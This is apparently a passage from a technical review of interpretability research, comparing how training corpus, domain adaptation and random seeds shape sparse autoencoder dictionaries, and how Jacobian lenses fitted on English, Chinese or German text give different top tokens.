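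On ordinary web text, the fine-tuned latents were active almost exactly as often as the general SAE's, while a typical residual latent was active much less often than a typical latent from either of the other methods. The fine-tuned latents also pointed in nearly the same directions as before fine-tuning, and their encoder weights had hardly changed. Because the encoder determines when a latent is active, the same texts still activated each latent most strongly, and anyone reading those texts would interpret the latent the same way. In the researcher's words, fine-tuning on physics books had made all the latents "ever-so-slightly more physics-y". The residual SAE's latents were less similar to anything in the general dictionary than the fine-tuned latents were.

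To judge quality, the researcher and a colleague took 100 random latents from the direct SAE for college mathematics and 100 from the residual one. Without knowing which dictionary a latent came from, they scored it 0 if it was unrelated to mathematics, 1 if it was loosely related (such as a latent for the word "dimension"), and 2 if it was strongly mathematical (such as a latent for base cases in proofs by induction). The residual latents scored higher on average, and a repeat with biology textbooks gave similar results. They left fine-tuned latents out of the test because their example texts matched the general SAE's.

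The training objectives explain most of this. Even in a mathematics textbook, verbs and punctuation are far more common than inductive proofs. A direct SAE starts from scratch, so it lowers its loss most by learning the common features of language first. A residual SAE gains little by learning them again, because the general SAE has already removed most of their contribution from h, so it can use its latents for what is left. Fine-tuning starts from a dictionary that has no spare latents and already reconstructs most of each activation, so a few million tokens change it only slightly. These changes still lower the loss, because small improvements on common tokens add up over a whole textbook, whereas a new latent for associativity would affect very few tokens.

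The blind ratings are limited evidence that the residual SAE learned better latents. They measured how specific each latent was to the subject, and a direct SAE must use part of its small dictionary for general language. That would lower its average rating even if its mathematical latents were just as good as the residual SAE's. The study also covered only one model and a handful of subjects, and the researcher called the conclusions tentative.

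### More domain text, and worse results elsewhere

The textbook comparison did not show how an adapted dictionary performs outside its domain. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, using much more text, 1 billion tokens for each of three domains. They trained a general SAE for a middle-to-late layer of Qwen2.5 7B on educational web pages, then either fine-tuned it or added a residual SAE with 1,024 latents, about five of which were active per token during training. On general text, the unadapted SAE explained 71.9% of the variance.

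| Domain | General SAE, on domain | Residual SAE added, on domain | Fine-tuned, on domain | Residual SAE added, on general text | Fine-tuned, on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.837 | 0.717 | 0.448 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.829 | 0.719 | 0.517 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.850 | 0.719 | 0.515 |

Fine-tuning again reconstructed the domain best, this time by a wide margin, but it made the dictionary much worse for everything else. On general text, the fine-tuned SAEs were less accurate and also less sparse, using 66 to 95 latents per token instead of 50. In the textbook comparison, fine-tuning had hardly changed the dictionary. The difference is most likely due to the amount of training, since the largest textbook corpus was a hundredth the size of the one used here, although the models and types of SAE also differed.

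The residual SAE avoided this damage, but much of its advantage seems to come from leaving the general SAE's latents unchanged. Koriagin and colleagues also tried adding 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the general SAE and training only those. After training on UN debates, this kept explained variance on general text at 0.716 and matched the residual SAE's 0.774 on the debates, though it needed slightly more active latents. The three residual SAEs could also be added all at once, with explained variance of 0.711 on chemistry and 0.712 on general text.

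However, a residual SAE needs a lot of training text. With fewer than 100 million training tokens, the new latents could interfere with general text and lower explained variance there by as much as 31%. The interference fell below 1% only after about 200 million tokens. This is a problem for safety work, because few dangerous subjects have close to 100 million tokens of suitable text. One could switch the residual SAE off outside its domain, but a monitor would need to detect reliably when a conversation had entered the domain.

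### Generating or retrieving the domain text

When a subject is rare in the training data, a team can write more text about it or search for some. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes the first approach. Even the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to biological weapons, so the team added synthetic documents on the subject to the training mixture. Before the change, the most relevant latents responded to materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. Afterwards, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to discussion of modifying pathogens, and another important one concerned the dispersal of viral particles.

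Anthropic changed the dictionary's corpus and left the model as it was, which helps with the confound in the frequency measurements. Sonnet must already have represented something close to these narrower concepts, or the new dictionary couldn't have found them. But the evidence is thin. Anthropic presented the work as a preliminary result, like one a colleague might share at a lab meeting, and did not report the share of synthetic text in the mixture, the number of new latents or the effect on other subjects. Synthetic documents also tend to resemble each other in style, so it would be worth checking whether the new latents respond equally well to text written by people.

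Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, searched for existing text instead. They started with a physics sample of 9,200 tokens, retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related text from a web corpus, and fine-tuned a general SAE on the result. They call this a specialised SAE, a name that the textbook comparison used for residual SAEs. Retrieval by meaning, which compares vector representations of the documents, worked better than matching keywords, and the gap was especially clear on a second test set of physics instructions and answers instead of research papers. Training for several passes on the small starting sample improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the instructions, probably because the SAE began to fit the layout of the sample.

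Muhamed and colleagues used the same model and layer as the textbook comparison, but they report that fine-tuning did cover more rare physics terms. They counted a term as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some latent's direction most promotes when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. Turning a direction slightly can change those ten tokens without changing which texts activate the latent, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Consistent with this, ordinary fine-tuning did not make the latents easier to explain. A language model given descriptions of them predicted their activity no better than it did for an SAE fine-tuned on general web text.

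The descriptions became more predictive when the team also changed the loss. Instead of the plain mean, they minimised a tilted average:

(1/t) · log( mean of exp(t · loss) )

When t is large, the worst-reconstructed examples dominate the tilted average. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the mean is 2, but the tilted average at t = 10 is 2.93. Concepts that the SAE reconstructs badly therefore matter even if they are rare. The drawbacks are a slightly higher average error and latents that respond to broader concepts.

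Muhamed and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, and then removed latents linked to gender. On a balanced test set, accuracy for the lowest-scoring group was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with SAEs fine-tuned on 8 million tokens, which the team had retrieved using five biographies. When they retrained the classifier after removing the latents, the figures rose to 89.0% and 89.5%, so the fine-tuned SAEs helped mainly when the classifier wasn't retrained.

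### Medical text and the splitting of concepts

The strongest published case for training on the domain alone comes from medicine. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained dictionaries on layer 20 activations from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). On medical text, these dictionaries explained about 15–20% more variance than Google's general Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size. Their latents include ones for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, while the Gemma Scope latents that medical text activated include ones for the word "often" and for "a" and "an".

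O'Neill and colleagues also found that a linear map from the activation predicted more of the reconstruction error in Gemma Scope's general dictionaries than in the medical ones. The general dictionaries had therefore missed structure that more latents could in principle have captured.

It is less clear how far the advantage extends. About 183,000 of the examples came from a single collection of entrance-exam questions, and the main results include no test on other kinds of text. Given the fine-tuning results of Koriagin and colleagues, the medical dictionaries are unlikely to do well on, say, legal documents. A small corpus may also make individual latents less reliable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and found that reconstruction often levelled off early, while the latents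 kept becoming more reproducible as the data grew.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, did test medical SAEs on unfamiliar text, though the task was retrieval. Their SAEs decompose a single vector for a whole passage or query, and are trained both to reconstruct that vector and to match questions to relevant passages. After training on one medical collection, the sparse models lost less retrieval performance on five others than dense models did, especially on the collections least like the first. Among the sparser models, smaller dictionaries transferred at least as well as larger ones. All six collections were biomedical, so these results are evidence of transfer only within one broad field.

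A second possible drawback of narrow data is splitting, in which a dictionary spreads one concept over several more specific latents. For Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco latent in the 1-million-latent dictionary became two in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. A monitor that relies on one latent labelled with the concept can then miss many instances of it. In a related problem, absorption, a specialised latent activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, warn that in both cases an inactive latent doesn't show that the information is absent.

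Narrowing the corpus could plausibly have the same effect as widening the dictionary. If a domain makes up 1% of web text, then by the frequency rule, a dictionary trained only on that domain would learn concepts about as rare as those in a web-trained dictionary a hundred times wider, at least when those concepts appear only in that domain. It might then split the domain's common concepts just as finely. O'Neill and colleagues note that splitting is worse in wider dictionaries, probably because of the sparsity penalty, but they argue that training on one domain reduces it by reserving the latents for that domain.

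Neither side has measured whether narrow training splits a concept across several latents. The medical study reports reconstruction and the quality of explanations, but it doesn't count how many latents share a concept, and it describes a standard absorption test, based on the first letters of words, as unsuitable for medicine. Muhamed and colleagues provide the nearest evidence, though it is indirect. Their physics SAEs reconstructed text better without becoming easier to explain, and they suggest that finer-grained latents may be the reason. So far, splitting is only a suspected drawback of narrow training, whereas poor reconstruction outside the domain has been measured.

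### Reasoning, code and agents

Several groups have trained dictionaries on the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used 430,122 sentences of reasoning about exam questions, averaging the activations within each sentence before training. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) trained two dictionaries for the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, one on 108 million tokens of mathematics with the reasoning included and the other on 65 million tokens without it. For code, researchers have sometimes used general-purpose dictionaries, such as Gemma Scope in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

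There seems to be no published dictionary trained mainly on long agent transcripts. The closest work is *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), which studies models that use tools when they don't need to. It trained SAEs in two stages, the second on When2Call, a dataset about deciding whether to call a tool. Reconstruction error jumped when the data changed, then fell to a new plateau. The jump suggests that tool-use text was unlike the SAEs' earlier training data, but a single decision about a tool is much simpler than a transcript with dozens of actions.

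General dictionaries have had mixed results on agents. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines web agents that try to use page elements that don't exist. The researchers applied a text-trained SAE with 131,072 latents to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and picked the ten latents whose activity differed most between these errors and valid actions. Most of the ten promoted words unrelated to the error, which the researchers took as a sign that SAEs trained on text can miss concepts that emerge when a model acts as an agent. But they had no agent-trained SAE for comparison, and Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a failed search for a latent can also result from the choice of layer, the design of the dictionary or an inaccurate encoder.

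In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had more success with an off-the-shelf dictionary. They studied a model learning to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, but ran its transcripts through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and used a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary to tag the text. Groups of related latents revealed changes over training, such as a growing habit of speaking as Napoleon. Of 29 hypotheses built from such groups, 26 significantly helped a language model tell early transcripts from late ones. However, they used the dictionary to describe what the agent had written, which is easier than explaining an error from the agent's own activations.

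## How much of a dictionary is due to data and how much to chance

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed, and two runs that differ only in their seed end up with different latents. Dictionaries trained on different corpora usually contain different latents too. That difference is little evidence of an effect of the corpus until it is compared with the difference between two runs on the same corpus with different seeds.

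### Matching latents across runs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one dictionary has no particular relation to latent 500 in another. Researchers usually pair them by direction. Writing dᵢ for the direction of latent i and dᵢ′ for the direction of its partner in the other dictionary, they choose the one-to-one pairing that maximises

sum over i of [ cos(dᵢ, dᵢ′) ]

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds this pairing efficiently. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, apply it twice, once to the decoder directions and once to the encoder vectors. They call a latent shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. Chance alone would almost never produce such a match, because in 768 dimensions the best of 32,768 random directions would typically reach a cosine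 similarity of only about 0.15 with a given latent.

Paulo and Belrose's main experiments used Pythia 160M, a small open model, and top-k dictionaries with 32,768 latents. Each dictionary was trained on the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Two such dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. Across nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries. Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared only 30%.

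Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. The description of one, abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, predicted its activity well, yet its closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. If the two dictionaries had been trained on different corpora, a researcher might have concluded that one corpus contained more case law.

Cosine similarity is also an imperfect test of whether two latents do the same job, since latents can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on image models by removing a latent's contribution, separately removing its partner's, and comparing the effects on the model's output. The effects nearly agreed for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary width, and for none when Li shuffled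 the partners. Cosine similarity predicted most outcomes, but Li's fitted rule required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96, so counting every pair above 0.7 as shared may overstate how far two runs agree.

### Which latents are stable

Paulo and Belrose found that two runs agreed more when training lasted longer, and less when the dictionaries were wider or had more active latents per token. Dictionaries with the original design (a ReLU encoder and a sparsity penalty) agreed more across runs than top-k dictionaries did, even at similar sparsity.

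In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) fitted 96 top-k dictionaries to GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and trained on 1 billion tokens of web text, and counted how often each latent of one run had a close match in the others. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With ReLU dictionaries of about the same sparsity, the figures were 81% and 0.3%. The more stable ReLU dictionaries explained less of the variance, 83.3% compared with 89.2% for the top-k ones.

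Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic about top-k dictionaries. On Pythia 160M, the average cosine between matched latents was 0.80 over three runs, and top-k designs agreed more than the ReLU design, the opposite of what the other two studies found. This may be partly because many of their ReLU latents were rarely active. Such latents get little training and can stay close to their random starting directions. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that trains inactive latents, which would reduce this problem. Song and colleagues also selected the settings that gave the most consistent runs for each design, so a dictionary trained with ordinary settings might score below 0.80.

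The most important result for safety work is that rarer latents matched their partners less closely. Latents active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners. The average was 0.84 for the largest group, active between 54 and 1,200 times per million, and 0.96 for the few most common latents. The invented concept A, which occurs once per million tokens of web text, would belong to the least stable group even if it got a latent. A single run is therefore least informative about the rare concepts that motivate a change of corpus.

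An unstable latent can still reflect something real in the model. If several concepts lie in one plane of the activation space, a dictionary can describe that plane with many different sets of directions, and the seed may determine which set it learns. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a shared plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents of different runs spanned similar subspaces, although the individual directions differed.

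The choice of seed can affect tests for a missing concept. If researchers look only at the latent closest to a known direction, an unlucky seed may make a dictionary look worse than it is. Rebuilding the direction from several latents, as the refusal study also did, is less sensitive to how a particular run divides up the space.

### How much data a stable dictionary needs

Seed studies keep the data fixed, but Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, using four types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million.

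The dictionaries needed little data to reconstruct activations well. Reconstruction was measured by loss recovered, which is 1 if the model predicts text as well from the reconstructions as from the real activations, and 0 if it predicts as badly as when the activations are set to zero. BatchTopK is a top-k variant that fixes the total number of active latents in a batch of tokens but lets the number per token vary. On Gemma, BatchTopK dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens fell short of the reference by 0.007 on average. At 25 million tokens, the gap was 0.002.

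The latents themselves took much longer to settle. Using the same definition of shared as Paulo and Belrose, Ghosh and colleagues found the following overlap with the reference:

| Model | SAE type | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
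| Qwen3 8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia 160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia 160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Overlap was still rising at 50 million tokens in every row. Many latents had an identifiable partner long before they closely resembled it. For BatchTopK on Gemma at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings were already the same for 67% of latents, although only 2.2% passed the cosine threshold.

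Even these figures may be too high, because the two runs seem to have started from the same random weights, and runs with different seeds would probably share less. In two of the paper's three example pairs of matched latents, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries. The order of latents is arbitrary, so this would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from different weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried selecting activations that lay far apart from each other, rather than a random sample, from the same stream of text. At 5 million tokens on Gemma, the chosen activations were 29% longer on average than typical ones. Dictionaries trained on them reconstructed activations less well, but a language model described their latents more accurately in 79% of matched comparisons. The best sample from a single corpus therefore depends on what the dictionary is for.

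Their theory gives conditions under which data alone would settle the matter. Let one dictionary train on all N activations and another on a random fixed fraction of them. As N grows, the two sets of directions become identical, apart from their order, if four conditions hold:

1. Both runs minimise the same loss over the same underlying distribution of text.
2. The average loss on each sample approaches the average over that distribution, for every possible dictionary at once.
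3. Training gets close to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
4. Every dictionary with the lowest loss over the distribution has the same latents, and clearly different dictionaries have a higher loss.

The seed experiments suggest that the last two conditions are the obstacle. Two runs on identical data minimise the same function, so they would agree if that function had one best dictionary and training found it. More data doesn't seem to solve this. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. Changing the corpus also breaks the first condition, so when two dictionaries from different corpora disagree, we can't use the theorem to determine whether the corpora or the training process is responsible.

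Song and colleagues argue that the fourth condition can be met. They rely on an older theorem about sparse codes, which requires that no two combinations of k latents produce the same activation. In artificial data with 16 features, a top-k dictionary of matching size recovered the features with an average cosine of 0.97. But when a dictionary had only 80 latents for 800 features, agreement between runs was just 0.60, and real dictionaries probably also have far fewer latents than features. The theorem also assumes a special set of examples. By its formula, a dictionary with 16,384 latents and 64 active at once would need more than 10³⁶⁰ of them.

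### Training on text the model writes

If some corpora cause more instability than others, a better choice of text might reduce it. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) propose training the dictionary on text that the model generates itself. They argue that an outside corpus contains inputs the model never learned to handle, because they are too difficult or unlike anything in its training data. The model's activations on those inputs may not reflect any concept it normally uses. A dictionary trained to reconstruct those activations would then learn latents that describe the corpus rather than the model, and these latents would vary with the seed.

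Cho and colleagues generated text by giving each model only its start-of-text marker and letting it continue, collecting roughly 100 million tokens for most models. They trained top-k dictionaries on this text and on outside corpora, with two seeds for each, and counted a latent as shared if the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and its partner's was at least 0.7.

The first comparison was between self-generated text and instruction datasets, which should be unfamiliar to a base model. For Pythia 2.8B, the dictionaries from the two seeds shared 29.1% of their latents when trained on self-generated text, about 22% with each of two instruction datasets, and 12.8% with a third, FLAN. For Pythia 1.4B, only FLAN was clearly lower, at 61.1% compared with 71.5% for self-generated text. The other two datasets came within 0.11 percentage points of self-generated text, or about 16 latents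 in a dictionary of 14,336. Text from the other Pythia model also gave less stable dictionaries than the model's own text, which fits the argument.

Dictionaries trained on the Pile were more stable than those trained on self-generated text in all five models tested, and dictionaries trained on FineWeb, another web corpus, were more stable in four of the five. For Llama 3.2 3B, dictionaries trained with different seeds shared 22.2% of their latents when trained on the Pile, 22.5% on FineWeb and 18.4% on self-generated text. Cho and colleagues suggest that web corpora are diverse enough to cover what these models have learned, while the self-generated text was too narrow. In the Llama 3.1 8B sample, for example, only about 10% of the vocabulary appeared as the first token.

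They also defined a "fake feature" as a latent that is active on more than 10% of a set of random token sequences. They reasoned that random tokens contain no meaningful concepts, so a latent that responds to them this often probably doesn't represent one. Self-generated text produced the fewest fake features in five of seven models. Both exceptions were Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, so their training data already included web text.

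The numbers are small, however. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 35 fake features out of 18,432 latents with self-generated text, 54 with the Pile and 50 with FineWeb. GPT-2 averaged 14 with self-generated text and 14.5 with the Pile. The measure also doesn't establish that these latents came from unfamiliar text. A latent that tracks position or the overall size of the activation would be active on random tokens too, and Cho and colleagues didn't examine what the flagged latents represent.

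The last test measured how accurately a linear classifier trained on reconstructed activations could judge sentiment in film and business reviews and the grammaticality of sentences. Self-generated text gave the best accuracy in 12 of 18 combinations of model and task, including all six on grammar. But in 11 of those 12, its lead over the better web corpus was less than one percentage point, and for Llama 3.2 3B on grammar it was 0.01 points. Web text led by more than a point in three cases, including by 6.7 points for Gemma on film reviews. The test used two seeds, with no published spread between them, so most of these leads could easily be due to chance.

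A safety monitor also has to cover whatever users send, including requests the model would rarely write on its own. A corpus of the model's spontaneous text could easily contain fewer harmful requests than a collection of real conversations.

### Comparing corpora against a seed baseline

Large differences in average reconstruction probably exceed what a new seed would produce. Loss recovered barely moved when Ghosh and colleagues cut the data a hundredfold, so chance is unlikely to explain the 27-point drop in explained variance on general text after fine-tuning on chemistry. Results that pool many concepts or models are also fairly unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic's link between a concept's frequency and its probability of having a latent is based on hundreds of names, and the advantage of chat data on template tokens was measured across seven models.

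Claims about particular latents are much less secure. The refusal study trained only one SAE on each dataset, so its large gap still needs to be replicated with other seeds. The textbook comparison, *Domain-specific SAEs*, counts the residual SAE's latents as newer than the fine-tuned ones, but fine-tuned latents start from the general dictionary and are bound to resemble it. It would be fairer to compare the residual SAE with a second general dictionary trained from a new seed, since many of that dictionary's latents might look new too. Cho and colleagues repeated each run, but they matched dictionaries only within a corpus, so their results don't show how many latents two corpora share.

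A sound comparison of two corpora needs several runs on each, so that researchers can measure the average overlap between runs within each corpus and across the two. If runs on the same corpus share 42% of their latents and runs on different corpora share 40%, the corpus has made little difference. If runs on different corpora share only 15%, it has made a large difference. Dictionary width, sparsity, number of tokens and chat template should be the same in every run.

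Every run should also have its own starting weights. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, report that one supposedly more stable type of SAE was stable because its runs shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma Scope dictionaries began from the same seed, so overlap between them may be misleadingly high. Ideally each run would also draw a fresh sample of its corpus, because the seed studies reused identical text and so didn't measure variation due to the choice of sample. One can take the same precaution with lenses by refitting them on resampled text.

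For a single concept such as refusal, the simplest measure is how many runs produce a suitable latent. Suppose half of all runs would produce one, whether trained on corpus A or corpus B. With one run on each corpus, the chance that A's dictionary has the latent and B's lacks it is 1 in 4, and this would look like an effect of the corpus. With five runs on each, the chance that all of A's dictionaries have it and none of B's do is 1 in 1,024.

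## Lenses fitted on English, Chinese and German text

A Jacobian lens is fitted by averaging matrices over a corpus, with no random starting weights, so the randomness in a fit comes mainly from the choice of texts. This makes the effect of the corpus easier to isolate than it is for dictionaries. Researchers can fit lenses on several samples from each of two corpora and apply them all to the same activations. In one such experiment, English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on at least 64% of prompts, while lenses fitted on two samples of the same language did so on at most 10%. Other tests suggest that the corpus hardly matters, but they measured different things.

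### Anthropic's tests of its own corpus

Anthropic fitted its default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 pretraining-like texts of 128 tokens each. This comes to 128,000 tokens, compared with about 65 million for a tuned lens. The appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports how the lens changed with the size and content of this corpus.

The tests used six sets of prompts that require the model to work out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets included multi-step questions, arithmetic, poetry and misspelt words. On one prompt, the lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red", at successively deeper layers. A lens recovers a concept at k if the concept's word is among its top k tokens at any layer. The team computed the share of concepts recovered at a range of k values and combined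 the results into one score, which is 1 if the lens always ranks the concept first. In a second test, they removed the concept's lens direction from the activations and measured how much the model's output changed.

The team varied the fitting corpus from 1 to 1,000 sequences. With only 10 sequences (1,280 tokens), the Jacobian lens beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more text helped only modestly. Taking the median over prompts instead of the mean made little difference, so a few unusual prompts probably don't determine the result.

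Restricting the corpus to certain kinds of text did not meaningfully improve on the default. Neither did masking some token positions, such as the first few in each sequence or those where the next token wasn't a letter or number.

The results are good evidence that a small corpus is enough for this kind of test, but weaker evidence that its content doesn't matter, because the appendix doesn't name the restricted kinds of text and a search for improvements can miss changes that don't affect the average score. For example, if one lens ranks "London" first and the Chinese word for London, 伦敦, second, and another lens reverses them, both recover the concept at k = 10, whichever word the test accepts.

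### One activation, two top tokens

He and colleagues compared the top tokens directly in two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. For each lens, they averaged Jacobians over 100 texts in one language from C4, a large collection of web pages. They took the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, at four layers, and applied every lens to the same activations, so any difference in the top token had to come from the lens. The English–Chinese comparisons used 80 prompts and the English–German ones used 90.

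One prompt was in Chinese and translates as "The capital of China is Beijing. The capital of the UK is". At layer 26 of Qwen, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦.

On Ministral, He and colleagues also measured the effect of sampling. They fitted two lenses per language on separate sets of 100 texts, each cut to 128 tokens, and compared the lenses both within and across languages. Most comparisons of dictionaries lack this within-language baseline. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which two lenses had different top tokens, from the earliest layer tested to the latest. The layers tested were 21, 24, 26 and 29 on Qwen and 22, 26, 28 and 31 on Ministral.

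| Model | Lenses compared | Earliest layer | Second | Third | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral | English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Ministral | English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral | Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen | English and Chinese | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
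| Qwen | English and German | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen | English and Chinese, ridge maps | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| Qwen | English Jacobian lens and English ridge map | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |

Sampling can't explain the gap on Ministral. At the earliest layer, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on all 80 prompts, while two English lenses disagreed with each other on about six.

He and colleagues fitted only one lens per language at each corpus size on Qwen, so there is no baseline from a second sample in the same language. However, they repeated the comparison with 300 texts per lens, three times as many, which should have reduced the disagreement if it came from averaging over too few texts. The English–Chinese rates hardly changed, and ranged from 54% to 79%.

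German uses the same alphabet as English, and He and colleagues excluded cognates, words with similar forms in both languages. The English and German lenses still disagreed on 80% of prompts at the earliest layer when fitted on 100 texts, and on 87% when fitted on 300, so Chinese characters alone don't explain the difference between lenses. But at the latest layer, the disagreement rate fell below 30% for German while staying above 60% for Chinese.

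The ridge maps differ greatly from one another, so the effect isn't specific to averaging derivatives. The last row of the table shows that changing the type of lens altered the top token on 49% to 92% of prompts, even with the English corpus held fixed. On Qwen, the choice of method mattered about as much as the choice of language.

The lenses' top tokens can differ without being translations of each other. To see how often the lenses differed in language, He and colleagues found the most common script among each prompt's top tokens across layers. For 39 of the 80 prompts on Qwen, it was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This happened less often with 300 texts, and never on control prompts whose answers, such as digits, are written the same way in both languages.

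### Different words with a shared feature

A small change in the lens can replace the top token with its translation. A lens passes a vector g to the unembedding matrix, where a token with row w scores g·w. In an invented example, g has two coordinates, one for the concept of London and one for language, with positive values meaning English. The row for "London" is (1, 1) and the row for 伦敦 is (1, −1). If the English lens turns an activation into (10, 1), "London" scores 11 and 伦敦 scores 9. If the Chinese lens turns the same activation into (10, −1), the scores are reversed. The top token changes, although the concept coordinate contributes 10 of the 11 points in the top score both times.

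Fitting on different languages would plausibly change the second coordinate in this way. Pushing an activation towards the concept of London makes the model more likely to write "London" in the middle of an English text and 伦敦 in the middle of a Chinese one.

To find out whether real lenses behave like this, He and colleagues built a tool called Sparse Readout Prism. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on activations. Each token's row becomes the average row μ, plus a weighted sum of a few shared directions dᵢ, plus a remainder r:

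w = μ + sum over i of [ zᵢ · dᵢ ] + r

Multiplying by g splits the token's score in the same way:

g·w = g·μ + sum over i of [ zᵢ · (g·dᵢ) ] + g·r

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the score. The word "bug" has a single row for all its senses. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", a smaller Qwen model scored "bug" above "insect" by 20.37, and the largest contributions came from features related to software defects. The features are the same for every lens, so researchers can use them to compare two lenses even when the top tokens differ. He and colleagues define the dominant feature as the one with the largest absolute contribution to the top token's score.

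In the London example, the two top tokens have the same dominant feature, which was fairly common. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens on 51% of prompts but the same dominant feature on 75%. Over all four layers, when the top tokens differed, the dominant feature matched in 44% of cases on Qwen and 60% to 61% on Ministral.

Beyond the dominant feature, the English and Chinese lenses also agree on much of an activation's content, though noticeably less than two lenses fitted on the same language do. He and colleagues listed every feature's contribution and computed the cosine similarity between the lists from the two lenses. Across all prompts and layers, the average was about 0.70 for English and Chinese lenses. For two lenses fitted on the same language, which they compared only on Ministral, it was 0.98 to 0.99. For unrelated concepts from the same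 kind of task, it was below 0.10.

Translation doesn't explain all the differences between the English and Chinese lenses' top tokens. At layer 21 of Qwen, the top tokens differed on 80% of prompts, but the lenses had the same dominant feature on only 26%, so at most a third of those disagreements can involve a shared dominant feature. At that layer, the choice of lens could change a researcher's idea of what the activation contains, as well as the language of the top tokens.

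The features are approximate. In tests on differences between token scores, the reconstruction had the right sign and an error below half the true value in 81% of cases for Qwen3.5-9B and 78% for Ministral. In training the dictionary, He and colleagues used English Wikipedia passages to decide which tokens' rows to sample more often and which scores to preserve. Half of the sampling was uniform over the vocabulary, so the training included Chinese tokens, but the dictionary may reconstruct them less accurately.

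### Whether models "think in English"

Researchers have used lenses to argue that multilingual models do their intermediate work in English even when the prompt is in another language. According to He and colleagues, the Anthropic team drew this conclusion after the Jacobian lens gave English words for a Chinese prompt. But a lens fitted on Chinese can give Chinese words for the same activations, so the language of a lens's output doesn't by itself show which language the model is working in.

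The invented example shows how a mostly English corpus could produce this evidence. A Jacobian lens is a plain average, so a corpus that is 90% English and 10% Chinese turns the activation into 0.9 · (10, 1) + 0.1 · (10, −1), which is (10, 0.8). "London" then scores 10.8 and 伦敦 scores 9.2. Qwen's normalisation rescales both scores by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their order. The top word would be English even though the activation hadn't changed. A corpus that resembles pretraining text probably contains far more English than Chinese, so this could easily happen in practice.

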